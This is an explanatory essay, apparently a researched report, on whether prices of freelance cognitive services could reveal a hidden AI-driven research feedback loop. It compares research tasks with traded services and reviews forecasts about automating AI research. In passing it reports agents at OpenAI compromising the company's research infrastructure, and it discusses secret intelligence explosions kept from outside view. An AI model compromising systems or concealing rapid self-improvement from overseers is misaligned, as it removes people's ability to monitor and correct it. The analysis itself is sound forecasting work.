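# The mismatch between AI research skills and the cognitive services sold in markets

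## The research feedback loop, the market for cognitive work, and the argument

A research feedback loop is a process in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, which improve the research further. A strong enough loop could compress years of progress into months. Most of it would run inside a few companies, on their own computers, so outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs. One possible sign is the price of mental work that people sell and AI can also do, such as translation or customer support. The argument is that if AI is improving very fast, people who do this work should be charging less for it.

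Whether that thought is right depends on what the loop needs in order to run.

### Good's machine and its narrower descendants

The statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a book chapter that later writers date to either 1965 or 1966. He expected that after the first "ultraintelligent" machine, such machines would design all their successors. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

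The forecast was wrong, but the reasoning behind it is still in use. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI's 2023 safety framework warned of a model that improves itself and so becomes able to make more improvements. Part of this loop is now routine. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) reports that the vast majority of people Clark meets at frontier labs (the companies that build the most advanced models) and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems, and that they increasingly have those systems write the tests and check the code as well. So AI already helps to build AI, but it is not yet clear how strong the loop will get.

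The breadth of Good's definition matters a great deal for prices. Good's machine beats people at every intellectual task, so by the time it starts designing its successors it can also translate a contract or answer a complaint. Modern versions of the idea require less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from AI that can stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and such a system might not be good at drafting a lease.

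The version that matters most here is the software-only takeoff, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability that comes from better algorithms, training methods and data while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. For example, a company might run many copies of an AI researcher on the chips it already owns. If the copies find a way to run the same AI on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which then look for the next improvement. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, and in Forethought's model the process speeds up only if each doubling of software quality takes less than twice the research effort of the one before. Fixed chips also limit how many experiments the copies can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Whether the loop would overcome these obstacles is disputed, but for the question of prices it is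 enough that it might.

### Why it could leave so little trace

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the software loop alongside two others that people worry about. In the chip loop, AI revenue buys more chips, and the chips run more and better AI, which earns more revenue. This loop needs customers. In the robot loop, robots build the factories, power plants and chip plants that make more robots, and this construction would be easy to see. The software loop needs no new factories, and it needs few new customers once a company has the money to keep its computers running.

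Automating AI research would also displace very few people. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 human researchers work on frontier AI, and Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations. If AI took over all 10,000 jobs next month, national wage statistics would hardly change. This is why, in a scenario 80,000 Hours describes, ten million digital researchers can improve themselves in a data centre while daily life looks much as it did before. Within a year, in that scenario, there are 300 million of them, smarter than people and ready for other work.

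The takeoff could still leave some trace. The fixed stock of chips is a modelling assumption. Forethought expects companies to keep adding hardware in practice, and data centres show up in satellite pictures. But most of the building would come before the takeoff, and, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* points out, a data centre full of AI researchers looks very similar to one that serves chatbots to the public.

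### Cognitive services and where their prices show

Cognitive services are mental work sold in markets, such as writing, translation, customer support, design and routine coding. Freelance platforms list hourly rates and bids for fixed jobs, and agencies quote by the word, day or project. When a firm hires a translator or programmer instead of buying the work piece by piece, the wage is the price. These prices needn't move together, even for similar labour. A freelancer can cut a rate overnight, while a salary usually doesn't change until the next review or hire.

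A broad price index is a weighted average of many such prices. Governments already run something close. The UK's Office for National Statistics, or ONS, publishes a quarterly index of the prices that British businesses receive for services. For each service it divides the current price by the price in a base period, then averages those ratios, giving each service a weight equal to its share of sales:

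index = w₁ × (p₁ now / p₁ base) + w₂ × (p₂ now / p₂ base) + …

where the weights w add up to one. The headline figure mixes mental work with sewerage, rail fares and parcels, so it is much broader than anyone looking for AI would want. There are finer series underneath, and ONS has one for translation and interpretation alone. A patient analyst could assemble an index of cognitive services from pieces like that one. It would inherit the limits of the pieces: ONS doesn't cover every service industry, it tries to record price changes only for work of fixed quality, and it keeps the last five quarters open to revision.

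Prices for cognitive services are a useful place to look for a research feedback loop, mostly because AI companies hold the better evidence. The companies choose when to announce their test scores, usually at a product launch, so a takeoff could be under way well before the public sees any sign of it. Mogensen and Stockton explain this in *Beyond benchmarks*, in their summary of an interview with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Prices are published on a regular schedule without the AI companies' permission, and they record what clients actually pay, which is a stricter test of usefulness than a benchmark. A client who can get an acceptable translation from a machine for pennies has a reason to offer a human translator less. If that happened quickly in many services at once, it would be reasonable to suspect that something had changed in AI research.

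There is also a political reason to track service prices. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan asked people who want governments to intervene in AI to name a continuous measure, tied to the real world, that everyone could watch. Cotra and Narayanan disagree about a good deal, but both want more measurement. Service prices seem to meet Narayanan's request.

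### The argument against watching prices

The case that they are a poor answer runs as follows.

1. AI research uses skills unlike those behind most traded services.
2. AI companies automate the research skills first.
3. Those skills transfer weakly to other work. (Transfer is the extent to which training an AI on one kind of work improves it at another.)
4. The gains reach customers late, or not at all.
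5. So broad prices for cognitive services say little about whether the loop is running.

Kokotajlo made a similar argument about economic growth in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), which objected to using world output to track the approach of dangerous AI. One set of AI abilities speeds up the economy after some delay. Another set, after some other delay, brings humanity to a point where it can no longer do much about the risk. Inferring the approach of that point from economic growth requires showing that the two sets of abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. Most of the argument still applies if "lowers the price of translation" replaces "speeds up the economy" and "drives the research loop" replaces the point of no return.

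Kokotajlo also argues that economic statistics could be a poor guide whether or not the important AI skills arrive together. If they do, the takeoff is probably fast and the statistics will lag behind it. If they arrive separately, the statistics may track the wrong skills. This argument skips the case where the skills arrive together but slowly, and companies sell each improvement as it comes. Prices would then be quite a good gauge of general AI ability. Much of the disagreement about prices is about how likely that case is.

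Premises 1 to 3 support the conclusion separately from premise 4. According to the first three, the loop produces a superb AI researcher that is still mediocre at other jobs, so the price of customer support would barely change even if the company sold the AI to everyone. Premise 4 applies even if the AI is superb at every office job, as long as the company keeps it for internal use. Anyone defending prices as a signal has to rebut both arguments.

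The two routes also come from rather different pictures of the future. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), which takes the first route, argues that every serious AI company is trying to automate one job, its own research, and has little reason yet to automate anything else except to raise capital or earn money. It argues that the remaining abilities are specialised and unrelated to one another, so automating research won't produce them all as a by-product, and other occupations will be automated later and more abruptly. Kokotajlo likewise told 80,000 Hours that the companies' actual plan is to automate AI research first so that they can go faster.

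Cotra's worry is closer to the second route. In the conversation with Narayanan, Cotra fears that AI's effects on the world will be "back-loaded", because companies will apply AI almost exclusively to further research. The system that eventually emerges in this scenario is very general and learns new jobs from few examples, so it transfers well, even though it reaches the outside world late. A person can therefore accept premise 4 while rejecting premise 3. Evidence of strong transfer would refute the first route but make Cotra's scenario more plausible.

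Premise 4 doesn't require total secrecy, either. A company could sell weaker models for revenue and keep its best ones for research, as *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* suggests. That post rates a secret explosion as somewhat unlikely, though plausible, and lists serious obstacles: employees leak information, investors like to see users, and training may depend on contact with customers.

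Coding is a difficult case for premise 1 because AI researchers spend much of their time on it and clients also buy a great deal of it. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, was about 2% when the test launched in late 2023, and by May 2026 Clark was reporting 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A gain of that size matters for both the research loop and the market for programmers. If research gains show up anywhere in the price of traded work, routine coding is the obvious place to look, and an index that averages coding with copywriting and call centres will obscure any effect.

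### The opposing view

The opposing view is that an AI that can do a researcher's whole job can also do most office work. The company that owns it will sell it for that work, because the world pays far more for ordinary work than for AI research. Prices will therefore move widely and visibly before or during any takeoff. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* defends roughly this position and expects AI's impact to be "diffuse and salient".

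Narayanan also concludes that a takeoff would be visible, but for a different reason. Narayanan argues that in many jobs, an AI has to learn by doing real tasks inside organisations, where mistakes have consequences. A company that kept its systems in the lab would never get them good at such jobs, because the ability comes partly from deployment. This directly challenges premise 4. It challenges premises 1 to 3 less strongly, since if an AI must practise each job separately, its research skill doesn't transfer very well.

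The two critics expect prices to change in different ways. Epoch AI expects a series of disruptive waves of automation, while Narayanan expects gradual change over decades, whatever happens inside the companies. Both reject the idea that the research feedback loop will run to completion in private.

### Whether prices move, and whether the movement means anything

The argument depends on whether AI will push down the price of cognitive services, and also on whether a fall in prices would distinguish a research feedback loop from ordinary AI progress, which human researchers produce with more chips and more data. The opposing view could be entirely right about the first question, and prices could still be useless for answering the second.

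A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance that a strong loop is running. Suppose too (these numbers are only for illustration) that a sharp fall in service prices over the next year has an 80% chance of happening if the loop is running and a 70% chance if it isn't, because ordinary AI progress cuts prices as well. Then prices fall sharply. The observer's new estimate should be

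(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. A dramatic event in the labour market has moved the estimate by one percentage point. Had prices held steady, the estimate would have slipped to about 7%. What counts is the ratio between the two chances, 80 to 70, and the size of the price fall matters only so far as it changes that ratio. An observer who took the fall as proof of a loop would be raising a false alarm: reading a price movement as a sign of the loop when it has some other cause.

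The ratio can even reverse. In the future that Epoch AI considers most plausible, larger computing infrastructure drives most AI progress and automated research plays a minor part, but the price of office work still falls. In the hidden takeoff that Cotra fears, the feedback loop runs at full strength while prices stay stable until late. If these were the only two possible futures, a sharp, widespread fall in prices should make an observer think a hidden software-only takeoff less likely.

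## What AI researchers do, compared with what clients buy

Premise 1 of the argument is that AI research uses skills unlike those behind most traded services. But AI research includes both work close to what a small business buys from a freelance programmer and work that has no market. Following a single project makes it easier to see which is which.

### From idea to result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn mathematics faster if the hardest problems came last in its training. The example is invented, but it follows much the same sequence of stages that eight AI researchers and engineers described when Owen (2024) interviewed them about their daily work for *Automation of AI R&D*.

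Someone first has to decide whether the idea is worth testing. A leading company has more ideas than chips to test them on, so this decision takes research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth the effort and computing power. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste in language models, separates strategic taste (choosing which problems to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach them). A researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips, so good taste works rather like extra computing power. In a software-only takeoff, the stock of chips hardly grows, so taste would presumably matter even more than it does now.

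Next, the researcher turns the hunch into an experiment, deciding how large a model to use, how to score the difficulty of each problem, and what result would count as a success. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also places the coding and the collection or generation of data in this stage.

Running a small experiment can be as simple as starting the program. A large one runs on many machines, and somebody has to watch it for signs of failure. Owen's interviewees spent this stage checking logs, spotting faults in the chip cluster and fixing errors. Chan and colleagues describe watching the largest runs as particularly tricky, because it depends on rules of thumb and interventions that staff improvise.

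When the results come in, the model does score higher on mathematics. The order of the problems might have caused the improvement, or the hard problems, which came last, might simply have resembled the test. The researcher has to work out which explanation is right, write up the answer for colleagues, and help decide whether to include the change in the company's main model.

These stages take very unequal amounts of time. According to Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a web summary of Owen's study, forming hypotheses is quick and implementing them is slow, and both are crucial. This makes premise 1 hard to judge from hours worked. AI researchers spend their hours largely on programming, which clients buy all the time, but the work that decides whether a project was worth doing looks much less like anything on a freelance platform.

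### Why official job data miss this work

Economists who study automation usually begin with O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks and skills that make up about 1,000 occupations. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most rely heavily on O*NET data. So anyone asking which traded services resemble AI research would probably look there first.

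Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) identifies "Computer and Information Research Scientists" as about the nearest O*NET entry to a researcher at a leading AI company. The first of the entry's 15 tasks is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That describes both a researcher inventing a training method and a technician repairing a payroll system. By this standard AI research resembles nearly every computing job, so the comparison doesn't help identify which prices to watch. The vagueness is understandable, since O*NET's designers set out to map the tasks of the whole US economy before language models existed.

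Epoch AI's alternative is a catalogue for this one job, with over sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses the same list, gives the categories short names:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the systems that serve models to users.
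- **Analyze:** the results of experiments, the behaviour of models, and outside work.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

Each category breaks down further. "Run", for example, has separate items for watching a training run, keeping the hardware working, and keeping the public service stable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It split tasks that need taste especially finely, because people disagree about those. Writing the code for an experiment and deciding which experiment to run next are therefore separate items, whereas O*NET would put both under "solutions".

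Every task also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally useful, for example to look something up or polish a write-up. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

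Epoch AI admits that the ratings are quite subjective. A deeper limitation is that the list describes how people do research. AI systems doing research might not need some of the tasks, such as writing a memo of key takeaways, if they can share findings in other ways. They might also make progress in ways that look nothing like current research, in which case a list drawn from human jobs would miss the important work.

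### Which parts AI already does

Anthropic has applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research and development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI was leading 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. No part that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

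Those totals don't show which tasks rank highest and lowest, but *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and web search, gives ratings by task. Nine of the people who built the model rated 11 types of development work on a similar five-level scale, then agreed on one level for each. They put two types at level 4: running and monitoring experiments, and the engineering needed to deploy a model. They put designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithm at level 2, where AI carries out procedures that people have specified and people handle the exceptions. None of the nine individually rated either design task above level 3. The other seven types were all at level 3.

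These are nine people's opinions of their own project, but OpenAI's records are consistent with them. OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text its researchers' coding agents produced. In January 2026, the largest share was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. That fraction probably understates how much planning the agents do, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for it may take thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says people continue to set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

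Owen's interviewees had expected roughly this order in 2024. Based on their answers, Owen classed prototype coding, debugging and monitoring training runs as easier to automate, and high-level planning and analyzing results as harder. All eight thought that automation over the next five years would concentrate on implementation, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. Another considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

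The optimists were closer, and even they seem to have been too cautious about the date. In September 2026, about two years after Owen's study, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system still needs supervision. People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

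AI is also taking over tasks higher up the list. Pistillo and colleagues mention a recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful job left for a human was setting the direction. AI therefore already supplies some of the tactical taste, and it would be a mistake to treat the level 2 ratings as permanent.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned that what the public knows about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Companies have published much more since then, but they still choose what to publish.

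### The research job beside the freelance market

A proper task list makes it possible to compare AI research with the services that clients commonly buy from freelancers. Overlap is high where the same tasks fill much of both jobs, partial where they share some tasks, and absent where nothing in the research job resembles the core of the service.

| Service | Closest research task | Overlap | Reason |
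|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Reporting findings and progress | Partial | Both need clear prose. A researcher explains results to colleagues who already care, while a copywriter has to win over strangers. |
| Translation | No close match | None | A researcher may build a dataset in many languages, but seldom has to turn one particular document into good French. |
| Customer support | Helping colleagues whose experiments have failed | Partial | Technical troubleshooting is similar. Refunds, complaints and account changes have no counterpart. |
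| Administration | Progress reports | None | Clients mostly want help with diaries, invoices and data entry, which are marginal to research. |
| Web development | Writing, testing and fixing code | High | Programming fills much of both jobs, although web developers also design pages and researchers also design experiments. |
| Machine-learning engineering | Building datasets, then training and evaluating models | High | The tasks are nearly the same, usually on a much smaller scale. |

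These ratings are judgements, and someone who buys a lot of technical documentation might reasonably rate writing higher. A "none" for translation means that an AI gets no practice at translating when a company improves its research work. It may still translate very well because the underlying model was trained on a great deal of text in many languages. Whether getting better at research also improves its translation is a question for experiments.

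The customer support row reflects some overlap between AI research and technical support. OpenAI's researchers used to take their broken experiments to colleagues, and several teams held office hours to help. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions. An AI that can diagnose a failed training run has learned some of what a technical support desk does, but not how to calm a customer whose parcel is missing.

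Coding is easily the largest overlap, and buyers also use AI heavily for it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which 47% of developers used AI tools every day. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that in the same year, coding accounted for about 44% of the traffic from businesses and developers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, and for 36% of use on its chat website. Administrative tasks were also frequent, but education and creative work were far less common.

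### Research code and client code

The price of coding is a decent gauge of the research loop only if the code researchers write takes the same skill as the code clients buy, and there are at least three reasons to doubt that it does.

The first difference is how much a mistake can waste. If a freelancer's web page doesn't load, the freelancer loses a few seconds correcting a line and reloading it. A flaw in the code for a large training run can waste days of work by thousands of expensive chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. This figure covers all the company's computing, including serving customers, but it gives an idea of what is at stake when an experiment goes wrong. A programmer working on such experiments has to know which to run at small scale, which to run at large scale and which to skip, so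 the coding requires taste too.

Research code is also kept in enormous private codebases. Epoch AI contrasts training a small model for a new purpose, which a benchmark can test, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code. An AI that learned to program from public code has never seen most of those lines. Owen recorded a similar doubt about organising training across many machines, because many of the details are missing from models' training data, though it was unclear how big an obstacle that would be.

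The most important difference is probably how people know the work is finished. In MirrorCode, a coding test described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), an AI must rebuild 25 real programs without their source code or human help. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest would take an engineer weeks or months to rebuild without AI. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56%. The target was always clear because each copy could be checked against the original program's behavior. The researcher with the theory about hard problems has no such original, so the idea can be wrong even if the code is flawless and passes all its tests.

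All three differences apply to difficult research code. Much of the rest is ordinary work, such as data-loading scripts, dashboards, tests and bug fixes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts writing code and setting up infrastructure as engineering, one of two broad kinds of work behind a frontier model. Anthropic does much of this engineering with Claude, the product line it sells. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into the company's production codebase around the second quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share was above 90% by November. Making Claude better at Anthropic's routine engineering more or less makes it better at clients' routine engineering too.

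Client work isn't always routine, either. A bank's payment system is large and private, and a mistake in it can be very expensive. Clients also often don't know what they want until they see it. So the useful distinction is between well-specified code and code that needs judgement, and both kinds exist inside and outside AI companies. Freelance prices mostly reflect the well-specified kind, because it is hard to quote a fixed price for a job nobody can define.

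The answer for premise 1 therefore changes as automation proceeds. While AI is taking over research engineering, the same progress should make it better at work that clients buy, especially routine coding. Once AI starts to choose ideas and interpret results, it is doing work that has no large market. Clients do pay for judgement, which is most of what management consultants sell, but a consultant's sense of which business to close seems very different from a researcher's sense of which training method will still work at a hundred times the scale. If so, someone watching prices would see much more of the early part of the process than of the later part that could close the loop.

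### How the two compare in size

Even where the tasks overlap, there are too few AI researchers to affect the market directly. Customer support alone employs millions of people, while 80,000 Hours estimates that there are fewer than 10,000 frontier AI researchers. If all of them went freelance, even the market for programmers would absorb them fairly easily.

The research side looks much bigger when measured by spending. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Divided among the world's 10,000 frontier researchers, that one company's spending comes to about $4 million a year each. This is only a rough guide, since part of the $40 billion pays for serving customers. But an industry with so few researchers and such large computing bills has a strong reason to choose each experiment well, and less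 reason to care about what a freelancer charges per hour.

AI companies also use a great deal of AI labour that never passes through a market. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 a year over 250 working days. The person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth a day, or about $1.75 million a year. These figures include managers and infrastructure staff, whom OpenAI counts as researchers.

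An index of service prices would not include this work, because OpenAI receives no payment when its staff run its own models. The work could double in quality or halve in cost without changing any invoice.

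## Why AI companies might automate their own research first

According to premise 2, AI companies automate research skills before the other skills that clients buy. The benefits of speeding up its own staff help explain why a company might do this even though the AI research profession is so small.

### The incentives

Gains in research speed compound because a company that improves its AI's research gets better at making every later model, including the next one that does research, whereas improving its AI's customer support lets it sell more customer support. Daniel Paleka's *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that this compounding happens mainly at the level of the company. A researcher who works faster mostly produces better models for other people to use, but the company can see which steps slow its research, train an AI to do them, and then move chips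 and staff to the next bottleneck.

OpenAI's researchers seem to value help from AI agents highly. The company surveyed 101 people for a report in November 2026, and the median respondent would have traded 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The trade was hypothetical, so the figure is rough.

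AI companies also have the right training material. Researchers do most of their work by typing, and their employer can keep a record of it. An AI company would have a much harder time collecting such records from insurance brokers. Paleka suggests using researchers' records for imitation learning, which trains a model to copy what people did. Anthropic had enough records to draw about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work logs, Slack messages and other documents when it measured its own automation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

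AI companies can even use such records to test judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, made a poor choice about what to do next. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic selected only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement overall. But a company that can score next steps this way can presumably also train models on them.

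The remaining incentive is that computers can score much research engineering automatically, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This is cheapest when a computer does the scoring. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

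Ideas are much harder to score, because evidence that an idea was good is scarce and may arrive months later. Paleka expects companies to try reinforcement learning on the whole path from idea to result anyway, but sees large and easier gains in the steps around the idea, such as fixing bugs, watching experiments and spotting odd data. So automatic scoring explains why companies would automate much of the research job early, but it doesn't show that they can soon automate all of it.

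### Steady progress in research, abrupt change elsewhere

These incentives are behind Paleka's 2025 forecast of steady automation in AI research and abrupt automation elsewhere. Companies are under constant pressure to speed up research, so they use any easy improvement as soon as they find it, and when progress is slow the problem is probably hard. Nobody pushes as hard on teaching or fiction. Easy improvements in those fields can accumulate unused until the companies finish with research and turn to other work, and teachers would then experience many years' worth of improvements at once.

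Paleka therefore anticipates a year or two in which public models are "severely underelicited" at tasks unrelated to AI research, meaning that they could do those tasks much better if someone trained them to. The forecast depends on a change in how models improve. From roughly 2019 to 2023, companies trained models on ever more internet text, and the models got better at nearly everything without anyone targeting particular skills. Since then, more of the gains have come from carefully chosen data and purpose-built practice tasks, so models improve at the skills companies choose. Paleka allows that reinforcement learning may come to generalise further.

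This combination would mislead anyone watching prices, because most prices would hold steady while automated AI research accelerated and would drop only afterward.

The research half of the forecast has held up fairly well. OpenAI estimates that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to The Rundown AI. Some of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Progress has also been very uneven across types of research work. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded unaided at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

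The other half looks weaker. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promoted GPT-5.5 as excelling at presentations, spreadsheets and web browsing as well as programming. That is a sales pitch, but it suggests that OpenAI put work into ordinary office tasks. Revenue is also rising. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold partway through 2026. But much of that revenue comes from coding, the one service Paleka would expect to improve early.

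In October 2026 OpenAI published a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model. Most of pure mathematics has little to do with training language models, so closeness to AI research can't fully explain the progress. But a computer can check a formal proof, just as it can check code. Perhaps companies automate whatever they can score, which happens to include research engineering.

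A model may score low at a job because it is underelicited or because it lacks the ability, so a low score alone isn't enough to test Paleka's prediction. A proper test would give a public model a modest amount of extra training in a job such as teaching and measure how much it improved. Large gains from so little training, across many neglected jobs, would support the prediction.

### The companies' targets

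OpenAI has the most specific plan. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI says it finished the intern on schedule and is making strong progress towards the 2028 target.

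By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 for each day of human labour in mid-August. eWeek pointed out that the earlier figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with a sample of the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model. They also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

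Other companies are less definite. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that Anthropic is publishing work on automating alignment research (research into making AI behave as people intend). He describes Google DeepMind as the most cautious of the three, saying that alignment research should be automated "when feasible". The start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised $500 million to automate AI research, and another start-up, Mirendil, has a similar goal. Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved.

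The companies might also decide to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend the company published its progress. OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. But demand for research is hard to suppress. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, experiments on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed.

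### The case for broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote Epoch AI's case that ordinary work is worth more to automate than research.

Erdil and Barnett's first piece of evidence is that research accounts for roughly a fifth of US productivity growth. Output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Official estimates credit private research and development with about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett add about as much again for public research. Much of the rest came from investment in buildings and equipment, better management, and learning on the job. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. And when a company makes a discovery, others copy it, so the company that paid for the research captures only part of the benefit. An AI company that wants revenue should therefore aim to automate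 ordinary work.

Erdil and Barnett claim that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, because research takes more than reasoning. It also requires agency (pursuing a goal through many steps without supervision), coherence over very long projects, and the ability to handle several kinds of input, such as images and screens as well as text. To illustrate this, they went through 14 tasks in the official US description of medical scientists. They judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those was among the five most important.

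Medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers, who don't prepare tissue samples or handle toxic materials. Without the laboratory work, the argument rests on agency and coherence. It is still a serious argument, because an AI that could run a six-month research project, recover from its own mistakes and keep colleagues informed would be useful in almost any office.

Erdil and Barnett doubt, too, that automated research would compound for long. If thinking were all that research required, they would rate a software-only takeoff about as likely as not. But the stock of chips limits experiments, and how much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually caps the output. One estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Suppose that AI research had the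 same value, and that researchers and chips started out equally important (an assumption made only to get a number). Then even an infinite supply of AI researchers, on a fixed stock of chips, could speed up research by no more than

(1/2)^(−0.7/0.3) ≈ 5 times.

A fivefold speed-up would be enormous, but because it is the maximum, it rules out a runaway loop. Erdil and Barnett admit they know of no good estimate for AI research itself, so the most important number in the argument is unknown.

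### Strategic value and revenue

The growth figures measure what research has done for a whole economy, but a company deciding what to automate next also has to consider its rivals. If better research puts it a year ahead of them, it may dominate every market it enters later, so it could rationally neglect customer support now even though that work pays more. Governments have a similar motive. A lead in AI, chip design, cyber operations or military technology could be worth more to them than cheaper office work, even if the office work adds more to national income.

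AI research is also a practical place to start. Researchers' salaries are high, so even an expensive AI can be worth running. No regulator requires a human to do the work. Failures do less harm than in surgery, for example, and one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. An AI that occasionally has excellent ideas is therefore useful even before it is reliable.

OpenAI's own use of AI suggests how it weighs research against sales to customers. By October 2026, its median researcher's use of agents had risen to $2,400 a day at list prices, according to EconoTimes. This use costs OpenAI less than that, but if chips are short, some of the computing capacity could have served paying customers.

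Even a company that cares only about research still needs money for chips, and that money comes largely from investors and customers. Because research is so expensive, Paleka's exception for work that raises money covers a lot. A company can put research first and still work hard on its AI's spreadsheet skills to fund its experiments.

### The shortage of practice data

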